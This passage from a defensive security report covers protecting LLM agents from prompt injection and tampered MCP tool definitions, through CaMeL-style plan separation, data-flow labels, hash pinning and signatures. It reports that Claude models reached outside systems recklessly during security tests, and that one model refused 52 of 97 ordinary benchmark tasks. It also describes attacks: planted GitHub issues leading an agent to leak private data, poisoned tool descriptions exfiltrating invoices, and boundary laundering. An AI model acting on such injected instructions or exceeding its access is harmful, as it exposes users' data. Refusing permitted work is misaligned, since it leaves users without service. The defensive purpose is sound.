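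A monitor that sees only a single run can use a stricter rule, which marks everything computed from a secret and never lets marked data out. This rule blocks some harmless emails and is easy to implement badly. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a leak in CaMeL that arises when a program skips a step. If the program leaves a variable unchanged only when a bank balance is high, the unchanged value reveals the high balance. CaMeL marks only the variables that the program changes on the path it takes, so this one stays public.

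### Purposes, data, combinations and mistakes

In the simplest kind of harm, the agent takes the type of action the user asked for, but it benefits the wrong person. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes. The attack replaces the file's contents with a different payment request, which the agent follows because the user told it to follow the file. Garby and colleagues report that both successful attacks on their system were of this kind, as was one of the two in CaMeL's original evaluation. Tracking the data can show that the account number came from the file, but the user had asked the agent to use the payment details in the file.

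A call can also serve its stated purpose while carrying data that doesn't belong in it. Microsoft (2026) described such an attack on 30 June. A finance team has an agent with access to its list of approved vendors, its Outlook mail and an outside MCP server that validates bank details. The person responsible for the service approves the server without a separate security review. A developer then changes the description of the server's tool but not its name or user-facing summary. The new description makes the agent gather the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary to its next validation request, supposedly to help detect fraud. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the server returns a plausible answer and quietly passes the invoice data on.

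Each action was legitimate on its own. The agent read the invoices with the analyst's permissions and called an approved tool on an approved server. A strict schema might have rejected the added field, but the server's author also writes the schema, and an existing text field would have worked too. Microsoft states that attackers used these techniques against a growing range of company agents in 2026, but its account is a composite that names no victim, so it can't show how common the attack is.

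Scanning the contents of tool calls can catch some harmful ones. In August 2025, GitHub began scanning tool calls that involve public repositories for credentials (GitHub, 2025). Such scanning can detect access tokens because they have recognisable formats, but it can miss confidential information written in ordinary prose, such as a summary of unpaid invoices.

A sequence of calls can also do harm even if no single call is objectionable. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner demonstrated this with GitHub's official MCP server in Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025). They set up an account with one public repository and several private ones. Anyone can file an issue (a bug report or request) on a public repository, and theirs contained instructions for an agent. The account's user then asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. It read the planted issue, then the private repositories,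 and opened a pull request (a proposed change to the code) in the public one. The pull request disclosed the names of private projects, the user's salary and their plan to move to South America.

A developer might want an agent to do each of these things on an ordinary day. The tool definitions were accurate and the server had no bug, so GitHub couldn't fix the problem by changing the server. Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, calls the combination that made the attack possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out. If any one is missing, the attack fails. The office assistant has all three if it can search a mailbox, read invoices and send email.

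*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examined four incidents in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems. The incidents happened during security tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet, and no attacker was involved. Anthropic found that the models showed biased reasoning, disregarding or misreading evidence that the systems were real, and pursued the assigned task recklessly.

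### Giving a check the missing information

Data-flow tracking attaches labels to every value an agent handles. One label records how far to trust the value's source, and another records who may read it. A value computed from several others takes on their strictest labels. In the opening example, the three prices would carry a label limiting them to company staff, so a check on `send_email` could block the call because the supplier isn't on the staff. An employee who wants to send the comparison then needs a way to lift the restriction. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) calls this declassification. It uses "endorsement" for the matching step that lets untrusted data influence a protected decision. Labels and explicit releases together distinguish *h*₁ from *h*₂.

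Narrower credentials work without labels. If the GitHub user had given the agent a token for the public repository alone, the planted instructions could not have made it read private data. Where a token has to be broad, a rule can limit how the agent uses it. Invariant Labs proposes allowing one repository per session. The check compares each call with earlier ones and blocks any call to a second repository, which would have stopped the attack before it reached private data. It would also stop a developer from using the agent to copy a fix between two projects. Limits like these also work when the model makes a mistake, in which case there may be no untrusted text to track.

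The reduction in completed tasks can be small if the permissions fit the task. *Bounded Agents* compares its system with Progent in live AgentDojo runs in which no attack succeeded against either. Under attack, agents using Progent completed 59.7% of banking tasks and 88.5% of office tasks, while agents using the interactive version of the *Bounded Agents* system completed 58.8% and 86.7%.

User confirmation is the last resort for calls that are hard to undo. Microsoft recommends it for access to financial data, external sharing and account changes. Claude Desktop also asked users to confirm each call by default in the GitHub case, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking. Data-flow tracking could make confirmation requests less frequent and more specific. Instead of "Send this email?", which is easy to approve without thinking, the employee could see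 "This email gives the paper supplier figures from three competitors' invoices. Send it?" and recognise the problem. Confirmation still fails if the employee can't tell whether to approve the call, for example when a false invoice looks like a real one.

### CaMeL, step by step

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues combined several of these ideas in CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, which they introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). They built on a proposal that Willison had made in 2023 to divide the work between two models, so that the model choosing the actions never reads untrusted text. For the request to email the latest paper invoice's total to accounts, CaMeL would work like this:

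1. A privileged model receives the employee's request and the tool definitions, before any tool has run. It writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It stores their results in variables that the privileged model never receives.
3. Where the plan depends on what a text says, the program calls a quarantined model. This model reads the text and returns a value in a fixed format, but it has no tools.
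4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and permitted readers, and carries the labels over to anything computed from it.
5. Before each tool call, a security policy, itself a small Python function, examines the tool, the arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

The plan might look like this, with `extract` standing for a call to the quarantined model:

```python
messages = search_mail("paper supplier invoice")
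number   = extract("number of the latest invoice", messages)
invoice  = read_invoice(number)
total    = extract("total in euros, as a number", invoice)
send_email("accounts@example.com", "Paper invoice", f"Total: {total} euros")
```

Small print in the invoice can still corrupt `total`, for example by making the quarantined model return 4,126 instead of 412.60. It can't make the agent search for rival invoices, because no line in the program does that. It also can't change the recipient, which the privileged model wrote before the invoice was opened. But if the program contains a conditional, the invoice may determine which branch the interpreter takes.

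Separating the two models stops some attacks, and the policies stop others. Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 combinations of user task and attack in AgentDojo's banking suite. In 97 of them, the attack needs a call that would normally never appear in a plan for the user's task, so the separation alone should defeat it. In the other 47, the legitimate plan already contains calls that the attacker could exploit, so the outcome depends on labels and policies, or on the quarantined model's resistance to the attack.

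In one successful attack in the first group, the separation broke down. The user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, so the privileged model wrote a program that could translate any instruction in the file into a tool call. Whoever had written the file could then choose the agent's tool calls, and policies would have had to stop the resulting call.

### Successors in 2026

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, which breaks CaMeL's guarantee even if every agent uses CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one agent queried a database of job applicants, a second sent messages, and a third coordinated them. They planted an instruction in the database. The coordinator never read the instruction because it was stored in a variable, but the coordinator's program inserted that variable into its request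 to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the request as coming from its user, and its privileged model added an email sending the applicants' details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every request between agents into two parts. One is an instruction in ordinary language, which the interpreter doesn't allow to depend on any tool output. The other is data, which the receiving agent keeps in variables with their labels intact. In tests on a version of AgentDojo divided among several agents, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and to 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that got past ordinary CaMeL used boundary laundering.

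Garby and colleagues were more concerned with whether the tracking itself is sound. Besides the leak through a skipped step, they found one in how CaMeL retries after an error. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest. They designed a small programming language, LLMbda, in which every operation passes on labels. Using the proof checker Lean, they proved that secrets can't influence public outputs, apart from what a program reveals by failing to finish. The proof covers programs that a model writes while the agent is running, but it assumes that the tools' builders have labelled the data correctly and put checks on the sensitive calls.

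The Randori agent first rehearses its plan in an artificial copy of the environment, where errors can't carry hostile text back to the planner. It then runs the finished plan on the real tools. The plan can include endorsements, which let named pieces of untrusted data reach a protected call, but the planner must write them before any outside data arrives. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. Both runs involved a task that asks the agent to make a payment as a file instructs, and both attacks failed when the agent couldn't use endorsements.

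A third successor, TACIT, has no separate planner. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have the agent write programs in Scala, a language whose compiler can reject unsafe code before it runs. Secret data stays in a wrapper. The agent can ask for a summary of a wrapped document, but the summary is wrapped too, and if the agent prints it, the user receives the text while the agent receives only asterisks. In 131 trials with each of two models, no secret reached the agent's output. Without the wrapper, the secrets stayed out of the output in 98.5% of trials with one model and 91.6% with the other.

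### The price in completed tasks

An agent restricted in this way may get much less done, because a planner that never reads the mail can't react to anything unexpected in it. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failures of CaMeL agents happened because the need for an extra step became apparent only after a tool had returned its result, and the fixed plan had no place for it. How much less the agent gets done depends heavily on the model.

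| Model | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | multi-CaMeL | Attacks succeeding, no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
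| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. It completed 91.1% of the other 45 without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran a benchmark of industrial maintenance work, on which ordinary CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's score by about 5 percentage points and Claude Fable 5's by about 21. The strongest models in these tests therefore lost between 5 and 21 points, while GPT-4.1 lost half of its AgentDojo tasks, so a company that runs a cheap or old model has good reason to hesitate before adopting CaMeL.

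GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the benchmark without any added defence, which raises the question of why anyone should use CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that these attacks may be too weak. They point to a large public competition in which attackers who adapted to their targets had some success against every frontier model tested.

These figures also leave out the most expensive part. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL with no data policies, so they measured only the separation of planning from reading. Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL on the banking tasks with its policies off and on:

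| System | Model | Tasks completed without attacks | Attacks succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |

The policies cut the number of tasks CaMeL completed by nearly half and stopped only a handful of attacks that the separation had let through. The percentages are rough because the test had sixteen different tasks, but policies also reduced task completion in other tests. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with policies on all 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, and it completed 49. In 22 of the other 48, the plan wouldn't have done the job even without the policies. TypeGuard, a similar system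 that Garby and colleagues cite, went from completing 15 of 21 Slack tasks to completing 8 when its designers turned the policies on.

The objection is strong against strict policies that only refuse, but much weaker against separating planning from reading, at least with a strong model. In many of the lost tasks, the user asks for a risky flow of data, such as paying an account named in a file. A policy can refer such a call to the user instead of ending the task. Randori's endorsements do something similar in advance. Removing them reduced its task completion rate from 75.0% to 62.5% with Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5.

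TACIT's results are mixed in a different way. On simulated customer service, agents that wrote Scala programs completed 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points more tasks than agents with ordinary tool calls, and on a set of software repairs, MiniMax M2.5's completion rate fell only from 43.3% to 41.7%. These tests show the effect of writing programs in the safer language more than the effect of guarding secrets. On AgentDojo, Odersky and colleagues describe TACIT's task completion as comparable to CaMeL's published figures, which is generous. With o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 52.9% of office tasks and CaMeL 81.4%, but with Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64.3% of travel tasks and CaMeL 1.4%. In 1,926 trials, one attack counted as a success against TACIT, because the agent quoted a hotel review containing the attacker's recommendation.

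Labels also tend to spread, a problem known as label creep. Once an agent has read one confidential message, a cautious tracker has to treat everything the agent writes afterwards as confidential. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated this without a language model, mostly with tasks of twenty tool calls, and measured the share of calls that ran under a confidential label. Splitting the work among more agents reduced this share, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Keeping the sensitive tools with a few agents also reduced it. Labels spread even when agents exchanged data only where the task required it, so someone has to decide when to remove them.

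A more precise tracker can drop a label when the data behind it did not influence the call. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which of an agent's inputs flowed into each call. In tests on AgentDojo with the small model Qwen3-8B, it removed more label creep than any of seven other methods, and significantly more than six of them. No attack call got past a policy against untrusted data. Because the method relies on estimates, it provides evidence of safety rather than a proof like that of Garby and colleagues.

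When used over MCP, CaMeL and its multi-agent version have the same weak point as the model that drafts Progent's rules, because the privileged model plans from the tool descriptions. Peters-Gill and colleagues treat these descriptions as trusted. They also had to lengthen them, because a planner that never receives a tool's output needs to know its format in advance. The poisoned description in Microsoft's account would reach the privileged model directly, and the model could then include stealing the invoices in its plan. A policy on who may read the invoices might still block the final call, but keeping tool output away from the privileged model would give no protection unless the tool definitions were the ones someone had approved.

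## Pinning tool definitions by hash

Comparing the hash of a tool definition with the approved hash takes a few lines of code. It is harder to decide what to hash, where to keep the stored copy and what to do when the hashes differ.

### The procedure, applied to `send_email`

When the company first connects its office assistant to the vendor's server, somebody reads the three tool definitions and approves them. The client creates a pin at that point and checks it at every later fetch:

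1. Fetch the complete list. A server may split a long list into pages, and Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) gives no guarantee that pages fetched at different moments fit together. A client that needs a consistent list should start again from the first page.
2. Write each definition in a standard byte form, so that two copies with the same content give the same bytes.
3. Hash each tool separately, then hash the collection of names and hashes to get one value for the whole set.
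4. At approval, store the hashes together with the approved text, the server's address or launch command, the user's account and the name of the person who approved it.
5. At every later fetch, compare the hash of the set first. If it differs, the separate hashes show which tools have changed.
6. Keep any new or changed definition away from the model, and either block the tool or ask a person.

Write C(d) for the standard form of a definition d, and H for a hash function such as SHA-256. The hash of tool i and the hash of the whole set are

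hᵢ = H(C(dᵢ)) and M = H(C({name₁: h₁, …, nameₙ: hₙ})).

The specification recommends but does not require that tool names be unique within a server. A client should reject a list with two tools of the same name, because one tool's hash could otherwise overwrite the other's.

The standard form is necessary because the order of fields has no meaning in JSON, and neither do the spaces between them. One published method, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, sorts the field names at every level, removes optional spaces, and writes numbers and characters in one fixed way. It turns the original definition of `send_email` into the following text, which has no line breaks in its real form:

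```
{"description":"Send an email from the user's account.",
"inputSchema":{"additionalProperties":false,
"properties":{"body":{"type":"string"},
"subject":{"type":"string"},
"to":{"description":"Recipient's address","type":"string"}},
"required":["to","subject","body"],"type":"object"},
"name":"send_email"}
```

Six possible changes would have these effects:

| Change | Hash of `send_email` | Hash of the set |
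|---|---|---|
| The server sends the fields in another order | Same | Same |
| The server lists its tools in another order | Same | Same |
| "Recipient's address" becomes "Recipient's email address" | Different | Different |
| `subject` gets the default value "Invoice" | Different | Different |
| The server adds a tool called `delete_email` | Same | Different |
| The names in the `required` list change places | Different | Different |

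The model can read a default value as a suggestion, and a server may insert it when the model leaves the field out, so a default recipient could do real damage. The change to the `required` list is harmless, but it alters the hash because the standard form preserves the order of lists. Order can matter in other lists but not in this one, so a client could sort it before hashing.

The model reads the definition as text, so reordering the fields slightly changes its input even though the hash stays the same. The client can prevent this by passing the model the approved copy it has stored whenever the hashes match.

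### Which fields to cover

Besides its name, description, input schema and annotations, a tool definition can have a display title, icons and an output schema. Hashing only the name and description, which are what a person usually reads before approving a tool, misses changes to the other fields. To measure the effect, *hardened-mcp-server*, a personal project by jkelly-dev1 built on the July 2026 protocol, combined four choices of fields with five ways of preparing them for hashing. It tested the resulting 20 methods on eight harmful changes and three harmless ones.

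| Fields in the hash | Preparation | Harmful changes caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Any of the five | 0 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Name and description | Sorted fields | 2 of 8 | 1 of 3 |
| Name and description | Sorted fields, simplified text | 1 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| All fields in the specification | Sorted fields, internal references resolved | 6 of 8 | 1 of 3 |
| Everything the server sent | None | 7 of 8 | 3 of 3 |
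| Everything the server sent | Sorted fields, internal references resolved | 7 of 8 | 1 of 3 |
| Everything the server sent | Sorted fields, internal references resolved, simplified text | 6 of 8 | 0 of 3 |

The same person designed the methods and chose the changes, so these fractions can't show how many real rug pulls a pin would catch. The individual misses are more useful. Hashing only the name and description missed a widened input schema, a misleading new title and a changed annotation. It also missed an added `x-mcp-header` mark, which makes the client copy an argument's value into an HTTP header that proxies between the client and the server can read. The specification warns server developers not to put this mark on passwords or access tokens, but someone who reads only the description won't see it.

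A pin has to cover everything the client acts on as well as everything the model receives, so the hash should include a tool's annotations even if the model never receives them. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists four yes-or-no hints among its tool annotations, with cautious defaults, so an unlabelled tool counts as destructive and open to the outside world. A client may use these hints to decide when to ask for confirmation. If a server relabels `send_email` as read-only, the client could stop asking for confirmation even though the tool's description hasn't changed.

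The first part of that rule covers all the text inside the schema, including argument descriptions, lists of permitted values, defaults, and definitions that one part of the schema borrows from another. What else the model receives depends on the client. jkelly-dev1 found that Anthropic's interface for sending messages to a model returns an error if a tool has any field other than its name, description and input schema. A client can drop the title and annotations or copy them into the description. OpenAI's newer interface silently accepted an extra field, which leaves the developer unsure whether the model received it.

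The project also tested whether five of the changes affected model behaviour, making 60 calls each to Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Most made no measurable difference. The exception was a change that added a web address argument to the schema, with an outside address as its default, and allowed unlisted arguments. Claude Opus 5 refused the task in all six trials. GPT-5.6 Terra called the tool in all six and sent an argument that wasn't in the approved schema, though it never filled in the web address. jkelly-dev1 concludes that changes to the less visible fields mostly deceive the operator and rarely affect the agent's behaviour. Six trials of one task per change are weak evidence for that, but the models' different responses are a good reason not to rely on a model to reject a bad schema.

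### Preparing text without hiding changes

In these tests, sorting fields and resolving references inside the schema removed false alarms without causing any additional harmful changes to be missed. Simplifying the text, by converting some special characters to ordinary ones, deleting invisible characters and merging repeated spaces, worked less well. It removed one false alarm, caused by extra spaces, but caused a harmful change that consisted only of invisible formatting characters to be missed. Those characters made the description appear to a person in a different order from the one the model received.

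Simplifying the text before hashing doesn't reliably catch lookalike letters either. The usual method, a Unicode standard called NFKC, leaves the Cyrillic letter "а" distinct from the Latin "a". It does convert other variants, such as full-width letters, to their ordinary forms, so an attacker could change the model's input without changing the hash. It is better to hash the exact text and accept an occasional alarm when only a space has changed.

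All 20 methods missed an edit to an online document that the schema referenced, made after the schema was approved. The definition itself stayed the same, so no hash of it could reveal the edit. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) forbids clients and servers from following such references automatically, though a developer may offer an option to do so. A client that pins definitions should either refuse to approve a schema with an external reference or fetch the document and pin that too.

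Hashing everything the server sent caught a planted field that hashing only the fields in the specification missed, but this difference matters less than it appears from the table. When it reads a definition, the official Python software for MCP discards any field that isn't in the specification, so a client built on it wouldn't pass the planted field to the model. Hashing the remaining fields is enough for that client. A gateway that forwards the original message to many different clients should hash everything, because one of them might use the extra field.

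### The first approval and later additions

Pinning requires a reference hash to compare later tool definitions against. The simplest policy is trust on first use, in which the client accepts whatever definition it receives at the first connection and uses its hash as the reference for all later ones. SSH clients have long treated a new machine's key this way. In both cases, an attacker who is present at the first connection can supply the reference. If the vendor's server sends a poisoned description on the first day, the client will pin it and treat any later correction as a mismatch.

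*ADR-004* (2026), from the MCP server management system MCP Hangar, rejects pinning on first sight as a security risk and requires explicit approval by an administrator instead. A company can also have one employee review the definitions and share their hashes in a lock file, so that colleagues' clients can check the definitions they receive from the first connection. This also helps against a server that sends harmless definitions to the reviewer and different ones to everybody else.

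The list of tools may depend on the user's permissions. An employee who is only allowed to read mail might receive two of the three tools. The hashes for those two should match the shared ones, but the hash of the set will differ, so the company needs one set hash for each level of access.

A tool that the server adds later has no stored hash, so a client that only loops through its stored hashes will never check it. The client should treat an unknown tool as unapproved, even if the server has caused no problems for months. The company may have approved the server because its tools could only read data, and the new tool may delete that data.

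Each pin also has to be tied to a particular server. In another of its tests, jkelly-dev1 set up a second server that reported the first one's name and offered an identical tool. The second server inherited the first one's approval when the pin was stored under the reported name, but not when it was stored under the launch command. According to the specification, the protocol doesn't verify the names servers report, and clients shouldn't rely on them for security decisions. For a hosted server, the client should store the pin under the web address it was configured to use.

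The stored hashes don't need to be secret, but an attacker who can replace them can approve a changed tool definition without review. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* notes that a local server runs with the same privileges as the client. Without further isolation, a malicious local server might be able to edit its own pin. A prompt injection could also make an agent with a file-writing tool edit the pins. The company can keep the reference hashes on a separate service, or in a code repository where another person has to review changes, as long as the agent can't approve its own edits.

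### What the specification requires after a change

The specification allows a server's tools to change over time, but not as a side effect of other requests on the connection. The server in Invariant Labs' demonstration, which switched to a harmful description after its second use, would probably break this rule, but a malicious author has no reason to follow it.

For clients, the rules about changed definitions concern whether a stored list is up to date. Once the list's lifetime has passed, the client should fetch it again the next time it needs the list. A server that supports the list-changed notice should send it to subscribed clients when the list changes, and their stored copies then count as out of date immediately, even if the lifetime hasn't passed. The notice doesn't include details of what changed.

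The specification does not require the client to compare the new list with the old one, show anyone the difference, or ask for approval again. The official security guidance requires the client to show the exact command and get the user's explicit approval before starting a new local server through a one-click setup, but it has no equivalent requirement for a changed definition. Rashidi likewise found in July 2026 that MCP did not require renewed approval after a change, and that the approval screen need not match what the model receives. The client should therefore compute the hash from the data it gives the model, never from the text on the approval screen.

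The proposal SEP-1766 would require servers to publish a SHA-256 hash for every tool. It was still open on 1 May 2026, according to MCP Hangar, and it isn't among the accepted and final proposals in an index from Model Context Protocol that runs to October. Its benefit would be limited because a malicious server can publish a correct hash of its new, harmful definition. The client would still have to compare that hash with an approved one, and it can already compute such hashes itself.

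### Changes while the agent is working

An agent may work on one task for hours, and a server can change its tools during that time. The client should check every tool list it fetches before any new text reaches the model. If `send_email` has changed, the safest choice is to withhold it until someone reviews it, even if the agent then can't finish the task.

How soon the client discovers a changed tool definition depends partly on the server, which sets the lifetime of its tool list. The official Python client caches the list for that long by default, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation, and jkelly-dev1 reports an upper limit of 24 hours. The project simulated twelve calls, 30 seconds apart, to a server that gave its lists a five-minute lifetime and changed its definition after the client had first trusted it.

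| How long the client keeps the list | Fetches | Calls before detection, after the change | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| As long as the server allows | 2 | 9 | 300 seconds |
| At most one minute | 6 | 1 | 60 seconds |
| Not at all | 12 | 0 | 30 seconds |

jkelly-dev1 describes the nine calls as exposed, which somewhat overstates the danger. During those five minutes the model is still reading the approved definition, so a poisoned description can't influence it. The server could mishandle the calls, but it could do that without changing its definitions at all. What the company loses is an early warning that something about the server is different. A limit of one minute recovers most of that warning for a few extra requests.

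### Existing tools

In its April 2025 notice, Invariant Labs recommended that clients pin both servers and tools by hash. It also released a scanner, mcp-scan, which stores hashes of tool descriptions and reports changes between scans. A scanner run only occasionally can miss a description that changes and reverts between two scans. A client or proxy avoids this if it checks every tool list before passing it to the model.

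Vercel, a company that makes tools for web developers, took a different approach in 2025. Its program mcp-to-ai-sdk connects to a server once, downloads the definitions, and writes them into the developer's own code. Vercel's *Addressing security and quality issues with MCP tools in AI Agent* explains that the model then receives these fixed copies, while the calls still go to the original server. A copy changes only when a developer updates the code, ideally after a colleague has reviewed the change. Developers can also save money by leaving out tools they don't need, since the definitions of GitHub's MCP server alone take up about 50,000 tokens.

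When a program uses fixed copies of tool descriptions, a later rug pull (a malicious change to a description) never reaches the model, even if nobody is checking. However, nobody learns of the change unless calls start to fail. Vercel overstates the protection when it says this method prevents prompt injection through tool descriptions. If a description is already harmful when the program downloads it, the harmful text becomes part of the code, and catching it depends on the developer reading the generated file.

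In 2026 Vercel added hashing of tool definitions to its AI SDK, a software kit for building agents. One function, `fingerprintTools`, sorts the fields and computes a SHA-256 hash for each tool from its title, description and input schema. Another, `detectToolDrift`, compares two sets of hashes and lists the tools that are new, missing or changed. The hash leaves out annotations and the output schema, so `detectToolDrift` would not flag a tool relabelled as read-only. The developer has to call these functions, store the approved hashes and decide how the application should respond to a difference.

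*mcpseal* puts a proxy between the client and its servers. It hashes each tool's name, description and input schema and writes the results to a lock file that developers keep with their code. The proxy blocks a tool when its description or input schema changes. MCP Hangar has a design for organisations with many servers, in which administrators approve hashes centrally and each organisation chooses whether a mismatch leads to a log entry, a warning or a block.

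| Tool | Fields covered | Where the approved version is | Response to a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel's mcp-to-ai-sdk | The copied definition | The application's code | None until a developer updates the copy |
| Vercel's AI SDK | Title, description, input schema | Wherever the developer stores it | The developer decides |
| mcpseal | Name, description, input schema | A lock file in the repository | Blocks the tool |
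| MCP Hangar's design | The tool's hash | A central list | Log, warning or block |

Hashes are also useful after an incident. *PLAN — P56b Tool Definition Digest Binding (Q2 2026)* (2026) describes a system that records a definition's hash with each decision to allow a call, deny it or send it for approval. An investigator can then tell which reviewed definition was in force at the time. The plan explicitly does not claim that the tool is safe.

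A developer or administrator has to choose to add each of these. The evidence on what major clients do by default is poor. *MCP Rug Pull Attacks*, by the security company SecureW2, states that most MCP clients don't keep a copy of the approved definitions for comparison. A company can test its own client by approving a tool on a test server, changing one harmless word in the description, and checking whether the client asks for approval again after it next fetches the list.

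### Signed definitions

When the hash of `send_email` changes, the company can't tell from the mismatch whether the vendor or an intruder made the change. A digital signature can help. The vendor signs the definition with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. If somebody without the private key changes the definition, verification fails.

*ETDI* (Enhanced Tool Definition Interface; Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) is the best-known proposal for signing MCP tools. The provider signs a tool definition that includes the description, schemas, version number and required permissions. The client verifies the signature before the user or the model receives the tool. The provider's public key can come with the client software, from a trusted key registry, or through a certificate system like the one web browsers use. In another version of the design, a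 trusted identity service issues signed tokens that tie a tool to its version and permissions.

ETDI also requires a new signed version for any change to a definition, and the user has to approve each new version. If the content has changed but the version number hasn't, the client logs possible tampering and asks the user to approve the definition again. The client has to store a hash of the approved content to notice such a change, so the proposal includes a hash pin.

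An older version is more troublesome, since the provider's signature on it remains valid. An attacker could offer last year's `send_email` to exploit a flaw the vendor has since fixed. Bhatt and colleagues leave it to each client's policy whether to allow, warn about or block an older version. In their simplified example code, the client only logs a warning, then stores the older version as approved. A real client should block it unless an administrator has approved the downgrade.

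The provider can also include a hash of its API contract, a document that describes how other programs communicate with the service behind the tool. If the provider changes that document, it has to issue a new version, which the user has to approve. This is useful when an honest provider changes its interface, but it doesn't verify the running program, which may no longer match the document.

The evidence for ETDI is a security argument and example code that shows it can work. Bhatt and colleagues don't measure how many attacks it stops, how much time it adds or how users respond to repeated requests for approval. They acknowledge that providers would have to protect their keys and that the scheme depends on wide adoption. A client that blocked every unsigned tool today would have few tools left, but accepting unsigned tools after a warning would let attackers easily bypass the signatures.

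A matching hash proves sameness, and a valid signature proves origin:

| Situation | Hash pin | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor corrects a spelling mistake and signs the new version | Mismatch | Valid |
| An intruder without the key edits the description | Mismatch | Invalid |
| An intruder with the key edits the description | Mismatch | Valid |
| The vendor adds a harmful instruction | Mismatch | Valid |
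| The description was harmful when the company approved it | Match | Valid |

A signature doesn't by itself show which server sent the definition, either. An impostor can copy the vendor's definition and its signature, and the signature will still be valid because the text hasn't changed. To prevent this, the signed text has to include the server's address, and the client has to check that it matches the server it is connected to.

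The invoice theft that Microsoft described began with a change to the description of an approved tool. The new description would have passed a signature check if the developer who wrote it had the server's signing key. A hash pin would have kept the description from the finance agent until someone read it and decided whether a tool for checking bank details needed thirty unpaid invoices.

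## Pinning the server's code and its dependencies

A server can keep sending the approved definition of `send_email` while the program behind it changes. If the company runs the vendor's package on its own machine, it can pin the program too. It can't pin a hosted copy, because the vendor decides what runs there. But most of the code in a typical server comes from dependencies, which are packages by other authors, and those packages have dependencies of their own. If the company pins only the vendor's package, all of these can still change.

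### What each kind of pin fixes

Suppose the vendor's server is a Python package called `office-mail`. The company could record what it has approved in any of these ways:

| What the company records | What stays fixed | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| The name, `office-mail` | The project | The release and everything in it |
| A version number, such as 1.4.2 | The release | The files on offer under that number, and the dependencies |
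| A commit | The server's source code | The dependencies |
| The hash of the package file | That file, byte for byte | The dependencies |
| A lock file with hashes | Every package file, dependencies included | Python itself, the operating system, and anything the program downloads while running |
| A container digest | The program, its dependencies and its system files | Anything the program downloads while running, and the services it contacts |

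If the client's settings give only a server's name, the client runs whichever release its launcher fetches, usually the newest. OWASP's security guidance *MCP04:2025* (2025) advises against this. Archestra's *Pin your MCP server versions* points out that adding the version number takes about ten characters. A new release then has no effect until someone edits the settings.

A version number does not guarantee that the code stays the same. Schütze (2026) reports in *Securing Python projects from supply-chain attacks* that PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, lets publishers add files to a release for up to 14 days. A release often has separate files for different systems, so two machines that install version 1.4.2 a week apart may receive different code. On GitHub, a project's owner can move a tag, a readable label such as "v1.4.2", to different code at any time.

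A commit is a saved state of a project in Git. Git computes the commit's identifier from its contents, so nobody can move the identifier to other code as they can a tag. However, the source code of `office-mail` typically contains only a list of the packages it needs, with a range of acceptable versions for each, so pinning the commit doesn't fix which versions are installed. CNCF (2026), a foundation for open-source software, describes the same gap in its build pipeline. It pins an outside component by commit, but that component may call another by a movable tag, and CNCF can't see which code the tag points to on a given day.

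A commit's identifier also doesn't show who wrote the code. In November 2026, The Hacker News' *Hackers Found a Way Around GitHub SHA Pinning* reported that attackers had hidden malicious commits behind pinned identifiers in GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service. Someone who copies an identifier from a stranger's suggested change should first check that the commit belongs to the project's own history.

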